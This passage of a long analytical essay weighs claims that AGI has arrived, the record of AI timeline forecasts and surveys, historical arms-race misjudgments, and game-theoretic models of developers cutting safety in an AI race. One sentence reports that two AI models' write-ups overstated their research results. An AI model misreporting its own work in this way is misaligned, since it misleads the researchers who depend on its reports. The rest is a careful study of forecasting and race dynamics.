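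The list is better for confirming AGI than for ruling it out. A machine that did eight of these things would be remarkably general, but most people could not do eight, even though they have general intelligence. The bet is also a useful record of Brundage's confidence. He risked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense only if he thought the chance of a machine doing eight was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

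### Can AI do its own research?

If AI could do AI researchers' jobs, that would be strong evidence for AGI and would greatly affect how fast the next models arrive. Epoch AI tested one part of those jobs in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published, which the models had never seen.

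The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that it failed. With this method, it gets its failed attempt back along with feedback, such as an error message about dividing by zero. The feedback makes different words more likely at certain points, perhaps ones that add a check for zero. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those words the first time, without the feedback.

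The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and developed their own methods. The best, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

This was a single, hard test. Epoch AI compared the models with a paper whose idea had worked, and most research ideas fail, so a typical human researcher given the same task might also have fallen well short. The result is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace a whole research team, but it does not show that the models were worse than an average researcher.

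Other evidence suggests that how well AI agents do depends a lot on whether they have a number to improve. In August, Anthropic reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had improved a model on all ten tests of bad behaviour they worked on. The agents could run an experiment, see the score and try again. Their best methods beat what experienced researchers had proposed, on average within six hours, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

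Agents did much worse when they had to judge for themselves what was worth doing. In Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day, and they stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model use. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that doesn't explain why the agents gave up early and left money unspent.

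The division of work between people and AI may already be changing. Infobae reported that one OpenAI researcher credited the company's coding agent with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and that another said an idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Who gains from saying so

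Both men had money at stake. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and investors would pay more for a company that had reached AGI. Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would get 400,000 more, according to Revell's (2026) *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* noted that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centres.

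These motives are a reason to give little weight to Brockman's and Huang's statements, because they would probably have been tempted to make them whether or not they were true. The motives are no reason to discount the FrontierMath score or the prime numbers. Marcus has spent years arguing that systems like Astra cannot be generally intelligent and would be embarrassed if one were, but that doesn't make his request for a definition unreasonable.

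### Which definitions Astra meets

| Standard for AGI | Did GPT-6 Astra meet it in September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Does many things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes, but so did the language models of 2023 |
| Learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Yes, with OpenAI's adapter |
| Learns *any* human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown |
| Matches a well-educated adult on a range of psychological tests | Unknown; GPT-5 scored 57% |
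| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown, and probably not |
| Does eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown |
| Matches the best human minds in every field (Hassabis) | No |

The Charter's definition matters most here because it is OpenAI's own. OpenAI has a test for it, GDPval, which uses real tasks from 44 occupations, but gave no GDPval score in Astra's launch post. On the version that Artificial Analysis runs, Astra ranked well below where GPT-5.6 Sol had ranked, according to Live Science. Together with the 41.4% on AutomationBench, this makes it hard to believe that Astra outperformed people at most paid work. Brockman's claim is reasonable if AGI means a broad system that is superhuman at some intellectual work and can at least attempt most of the rest, but it was premature by the Charter's definition.

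## How AI forecasts have fared in larger samples

People remember Simon's and Minsky's predictions partly because they were bold, so such famous cases can't show how often AI forecasts fail or in which direction. Larger collections of forecasts are better evidence, though each has gaps.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. I. J. Good's 1970 forecast of 1994, give or take ten years, would become 1994. This made the forecasts comparable but discarded the ranges, so the data can't show whether forecasters'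 ranges were too narrow.

Forecasts were often fifty years apart, but the most common answer was about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) that they attributed to other people, such as journalists. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their dates had been about as far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the forecasts. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but somebody who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

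In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. Because of the error, their study is not good evidence that experts forecast AI no better than journalists do.

The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts by individuals from a later version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser counts another 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists, and contractors working with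 his institute searched for the forecasts, so the contractors may have found mostly what their own acquaintances had written. Researchers elsewhere might have given quite different dates. The collection also has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, too few to show what people expected during the expert-systems boom.

Even a real cluster at twenty years would not prove that forecasters were biased. Suppose a researcher thinks AI needs one unpredictable discovery, which has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. She should therefore give even odds of AI within twenty years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, she should again give even odds for the next twenty. Her predicted date would keep getting later even though she had made no mistake. If she is calibrated, about half of such forecasts should come true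 in time. The fifteen failures in the collection are weaker evidence of miscalibration than they seem, because they all concern the same event.

### What researchers answered, and what they were answering

Surveys avoid part of this problem because researchers choose whom to ask. The earliest that Muehlhauser found is the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. It asked when there would be "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level". Of the respondents, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. No such system existed in 2022, fifty years after the survey, so nearly three in five had been too optimistic. The famous names were therefore not alone in their overoptimism, though a large minority of the field did not share it.

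The next such survey Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of even odds that by about 2040–2050 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports how researchers answered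 the same questions in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers from the same two conferences, using a slightly easier definition, and got a date of 2060. The forecast date for AI to do every task hardly moved in six years, a period that included the release of GPT-3. Between the last two surveys, little more than a year apart, it moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released in that interval. The 2023 survey covered four more conferences and journals, but people who had published at the original two gave very similar answers, so the change in sample does not explain the jump.

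In 2023 the date in the second column was 69 years later than the date in the first. The two should nearly match, since a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job better too. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ. One possible reason is that the group asked about jobs first had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated.

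A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist by certain years. Someone who answers "2040" to the first question should answer "50%" if asked about 2040. But in 2023, answers to the first question put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the published date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's few numbers and then combine the curves. Most respondents were probably making up an answer on the spot, since only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would exist.

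Who is asked matters as much as how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI scientists, economists and others, along with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a system on sale that beat 90% of professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

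Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' forecast therefore implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and even odds only in the late 2050s. By contrast, half of the 421 people who took an online forecasting survey around the end of 2024 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their question covered every task, apparently including physical ones, which should have made their date later. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and its posts on X, and many were young and worked in AI.

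Well-known forecasters' predicted dates for AGI generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026, according to *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026).

### When AI did particular tasks

Nobody can yet fully score a forecast for 2050, but the surveys of 2016 and 2022 also asked about 32 smaller milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the median predicted dates with the dates AI reached those milestones, as of 2023. Some of his comparisons follow, with the one for proving theorems updated.

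| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
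| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

Alexander found that the 2016 group had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, as one would expect of unbiased forecasters. He was especially impressed that they had got the essay milestone exactly right, but that result depends on how the answers are combined. He used the median answer, 2023, while Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities and published 2026 from the same survey.

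The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. The count is lopsided partly because Alexander made it in 2023 and the earliest date in the list was 2024, so a milestone could be early but not yet late. It is harder to excuse that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, or that they expected a poker program in 2027 although one had beaten professionals in 2019. The people who judged the milestones for Alexander said ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those five to take four to ten years.

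Alexander thinks respondents answer partly by feel, so that a task of medium difficulty is always "five to ten years away". This habit can make forecasts look accurate in one survey and inaccurate in the next. Respondents' dates would have moved six years between the surveys if they had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. The median shift was three years.

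AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or routinely prove publishable theorems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30% or lower, and another quarter put it at 81% or higher. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. A forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, and a forecast of 81% gets 0.04.

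### Forecasts that people scored

Most of these researchers had no practice at forecasting. Metaculus is a website where people forecast thousands of events, see their scores, and contribute to a combined forecast that gives more weight to those with good records. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament there with 111 questions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

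On average, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto points out that the questions about computing power and papers had less to do with AI than they seem to. Some concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the paper counts may have depended on conference deadlines.

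The forecasts were not very accurate either. On Metaculus's scale, higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treats every possible answer as equally likely scores 0. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 70% of them beat 0. The average for all numeric questions on the site was 2.17. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or these questions may just have been harder.

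The 421 people in the online survey mentioned above predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Some also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and Epoch AI later analysed the results.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
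|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
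| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was very good on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The 80% ranges for the benchmarks contained the answer 70% to 87% of the time, far better than people usually manage in general-knowledge quizzes. Only about a third of those who answered a question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. But it seems possible to avoid overprecision about AI when the question is clear and the answer is only a year away.

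The forecasters' biggest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, as the companies were already taking in about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue instead grew by a factor of 4.8. The forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they expected unusually fast progress.

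The survey's forecasters did no better than chance on whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the world is, naively, roughly on track for high-level machine intelligence in 2030, since these forecasters were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date. But in the survey itself, people who expected it after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about how much the tests have to do with replacing human workers. A good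 record on benchmarks is therefore weak support for anyone's date for AGI.

Only partial scores exist for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

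In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, chose five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by December and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was still far from one of the harder ones, organising a wedding for 100 guests. She counted another harder task, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, as done "in spirit" because AI had the results but still explained them badly.

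By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the tasks and arguably a few more. That fits Cotra's forecast quite well, since her probabilities implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of December. Cotra herself, however, judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the annual report's own forecasts. Of the ten made in 2025, two came true, five partly did and three failed. Of the 59 from earlier years, 31 came true. The forecasts had no stated probabilities, so these figures can't show whether the authors were too confident.

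### Were the builders too early and everyone else too late?

Every forecast of human-level AI that has clearly failed was too early, partly because no forecast can be shown to be too late until such a machine exists. If AGI arrives in 2030, the forecasts of researchers surveyed in 2016 will have been about 30 years too late on one wording of the question and more than a century too late on the other.

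These samples also don't show whether people building AI are more optimistic than their colleagues, because none of the surveys compares the dates predicted by people leading AI projects with those predicted by everyone else. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities, and in 2023 people in industry were less likely to reply. The evidence that builders tend to predict dates that are too early still comes mainly from individual cases, such as Lenat's, and from lab leaders' promises. People notice those cases partly because they failed.

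There is better evidence that the wider field has expected progress to be too slow, though it covers only some subjects and mostly recent years. Researchers underestimated progress in language and mathematics by years or decades, and even enthusiasts underestimated revenue. But Angry Birds and laundry took longer than the 2016 group expected. Sceptics who point to the failures of the 1960s and enthusiasts who point to 2022 can both be right, because the sceptics are talking about dates for human-level machines and the enthusiasts about particular tasks.

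### Forecasts of who will be first

Grace and her colleagues did not ask survey respondents which company or country would build human-level AI first. The survey about 2025 did not include that question either, and it covered the three companies' revenue only as a combined total. Prediction markets such as Polymarket have taken bets on which company's model will top a leaderboard at the end of a month, but that is a much smaller achievement than building human-level AI first. Most of the recorded forecasts about who will be first come from people with a stake in the outcome, such as Musk in his emails about OpenAI and DeepMind.

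There is therefore no base rate for how often a group that expects to be first is right. It would not be hard to start collecting one by asking staff at every leading lab, and some outsiders, for the probability that each lab will reach a defined milestone first. If staff at each lab gave their own lab a much higher probability than everyone else did, and the probabilities they gave their own labs added up to well over 100%, that would be good evidence of overplacement before any lab had reached the milestone.

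## When racers misjudge who is ahead: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and experiments

Nobody knows yet who will build AGI first, but historians know who was ahead in two weapons races of the last century. In both, many Americans with access to secret information believed their country was behind when it was ahead. Western governments later made a similar mistake about Japan's computers.

### The German bomb

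The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging American work on uranium. German scientists had been the first to split the atom, and Szilárd, a Jewish refugee, feared that Hitler would get a bomb.

This fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have any. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that its physicists were as good as his own and had started earlier. This assumption was a sensible precaution, but it also helped him argue for speeding up his own work.

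German physicists knew a bomb was possible, but at about the time Compton wrote his memo, German leaders were deciding not to make it a priority. They thought it would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany continued its research but never organised it into a large industrial project.

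The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a source inside Germany, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat that conclusion as final while a German bomb remained possible. That November Samuel Goudsmit, whose team followed the Allied armies and searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

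The race was close at first. The United States and Germany were at a similar stage until 1942, so it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. That fear became harder to justify in 1944, but by then the project no longer depended on it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Some people think that misjudging Germany's progress brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. The United States might well have spent much less on them without the war, but that figure is a guess.

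### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in February 1959 that the country was mass-producing them. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a formerly secret history of the CIA's work on the subject, recounts that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact a few months later.

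Some signs already suggested that the Soviet programme was slower than Americans feared. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August it counted only 15. The intelligence agencies agreed that this was not a crash programme. They still assumed the Soviets would build large numbers of the missile they were testing, but disagreed about how many.

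| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
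| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

Even the lowest figure in the first row for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The agencies were also too sure of their range. According to the text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, all of them thought more than 200 launchers by that date was unlikely, but none seems to have allowed for as few as four.

In the spring of 1960 analysts examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, so somebody should have noticed it. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the analysts had to prove a negative, which they could do only by checking every place the missiles might be. Groves had faced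 the same difficulty with the German bomb.

Satellites made it possible for American intelligence agencies to correct their estimates of Soviet missiles. The first successful one, in August 1960, took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by American U-2 spy planes. The next spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 most agencies had cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, and their new forecast for 1963 was right. Bird and Bird judge that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably had been since 1959.

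Daniel Ellsberg was then a young RAND analyst working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. He later recalled that he had not joined RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He also remembered the new estimate as giving the Soviets exactly four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The Soviets did have four, but the September estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, did not give that number.

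Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had deliberately passed up his chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and so was probably not planning world conquest. The intelligence agencies thought instead that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and move quickly to a better model. The Soviets also had an estimated 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. So although Americans were wrong about who was ahead in ICBMs, they were right that the Soviets were building up their missile forces.

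Money probably affected the American estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, its rivals for funds, gave the lowest. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, apparently because they started from different assumptions. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and partly blames people who publicly compared estimated Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The CIA had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison was poor, since the Soviet figures were guesses.

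### Two teams and a choice about safety

False beliefs about a rival can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

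A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and nothing if there is a disaster. In the most hostile version of the race, it also gets nothing if its rival's AI works. Suppose two such teams compete with µ = 2, and Team A has a capability of 1.2 while Team B has 0.9. Their choices depend on what they know.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and now it has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which also costs 0.005. It gains nothing, so both teams choose total safety.
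- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice is a safety level of half its capability, which is 0.6 for A and 0.45 for B. A wins by 0.6 to 0.45, with a 40% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B would rather gamble than lose, and with no precautions at all it scores 0.9. To keep B from overtaking, A has to score 0.9 too, so it cuts its safety to 0.3. The risk of disaster is 70%.

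Information can also reduce risk. If A has a capability of 1.8 and B has 0.6, and both know this, A can take every precaution and still win. If A knew only its own capability, it would accept a 10% risk.

| Capabilities | Risk if nobody knows any | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

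On average, more information makes this race more dangerous, because the extra risk in close races outweighs the safety that a clear leader gains. But when the teams are less hostile, learning the rival's capability as well as their own can reduce the risk. If a team gets half a point when its rival succeeds, and µ is only 0.5, the average risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams know both capabilities. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either capability.

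The teams in this model have only true information, but the same rules show what a mistake would do. Suppose A has 1.8 and B has 0.6, but A believes B has 1.5. A will cut its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70% risk of disaster in a race it could have won without any risk. This resembles the American mistake. A would do the same if B really had 1.5, so a well-founded fear, like the one OpenAI's founders had of DeepMind, can be just as dangerous.

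Now suppose that A has 1.2 and B has 0.9, but A is so sure of a big lead that it takes every precaution. A's score is then 0.2, so B can win with a safety level just below 0.7. A loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 30% instead of 70%. In this model, a leader that is too sure of its position mainly hurts its own chance of winning, and it endangers everyone else less than a leader that is too afraid. This result depends on the leader using its supposed lead to take more precautions, which it might not do if it were also too sure that its AI was safe.

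### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each participant ran a company racing against one other. In every round, participants chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

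Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

After the first round, the groups with a 60% and a 90% maximum both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices.

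The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57% of the time. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, being further behind was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again.

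The rival's last move was a much better predictor. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This suggests that a company might cut corners because it believes its rival is doing so, even if the company is ahead. The researchers warn, though, that these are associations and that each choice depended on everything earlier in the game.

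The game could not test the effect of a false belief about who was ahead, because players saw each other's choices and progress after every round. It also could not show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, since everyone had a rival. Only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the race. The choices of individuals playing for £2 also don't show how often a company with investors and safety staff, or a government with an army, would take a comparable risk.

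### Does certainty encourage racing?

In May 2026 Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that could either race to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work, or pause. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing it until it is safe. A country that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

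$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

Here Δ is the size of its lead and σ is what the researchers call technological uncertainty. They conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing by making the leader self-confident and the laggard desperate.

The model gives these results when the lead is 0.1, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good.

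| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning if both pause | 27% | 38% |
| Laggard's chance of winning if only it races | 62% | 56% |
| Best choice for both countries | Race | Pause |

When σ is 0.1, racing adds 35 percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning, enough to make the risk worthwhile. The leader would prefer that both pause, but it races because it knows the laggard will. When σ is 0.2, racing adds only 18 points, and both countries do better by pausing.

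However, σ measures how much luck affects which country wins, not doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In these equations, one of the two countries always wins, however large σ is. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that countries are more tempted to cut corners when they think a little extra speed will decide the race.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard's fear also matters more than the leader's confidence. With σ at 0.2, a laggard that was 0.1 behind but believed it was 0.5 behind would race even if the leader paused, because it would think it had little chance otherwise. A leader that overestimates its lead is more willing to pause and so may be overtaken, much like the overconfident team in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues did not include uncertainty about the size of the lead, but they expect it would make a pause easier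 to sustain. The missile gap is a reason to doubt this, because American analysts who were unsure how many missiles the Soviets would build mostly forecast hundreds within a few years.

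## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much weight confidence deserves

People in the weapons races mostly misjudged the other side, while groups in the AI cases have more often misjudged their own work. The table sorts the main claims by whether they concern know-how, timing or rank.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence held at the time | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion and prove an important theorem, among other things | Know-how, timing | Proofs in elementary logic, a fair game of checkers | 1967 | All four predictions missed |
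| Press report, 1958: a Perceptron will read and write | Know-how, timing | It learned to tell left from right | About 1959 | Missed; later neural networks did it |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers are near their limit | Know-how | Stalled work on chess and translation | None | Right about symbolic programs, wrong about digital computers |
| Japan's planners, 1981: computers that translate and take dictation, and technical leadership | All three | Small AI programs, strong hardware companies | 1990 | Built a parallel computer late; missed the language goals |
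| Lenat, 1985: Cyc will learn by reading | Know-how, timing | Two programs that had stalled | About 1995 | Missed |
| Goertzel, 1998–2001: Webmind has the right design and is ahead | Know-how, rank | A design that seemed complete | None | Company closed; no thinking machine |
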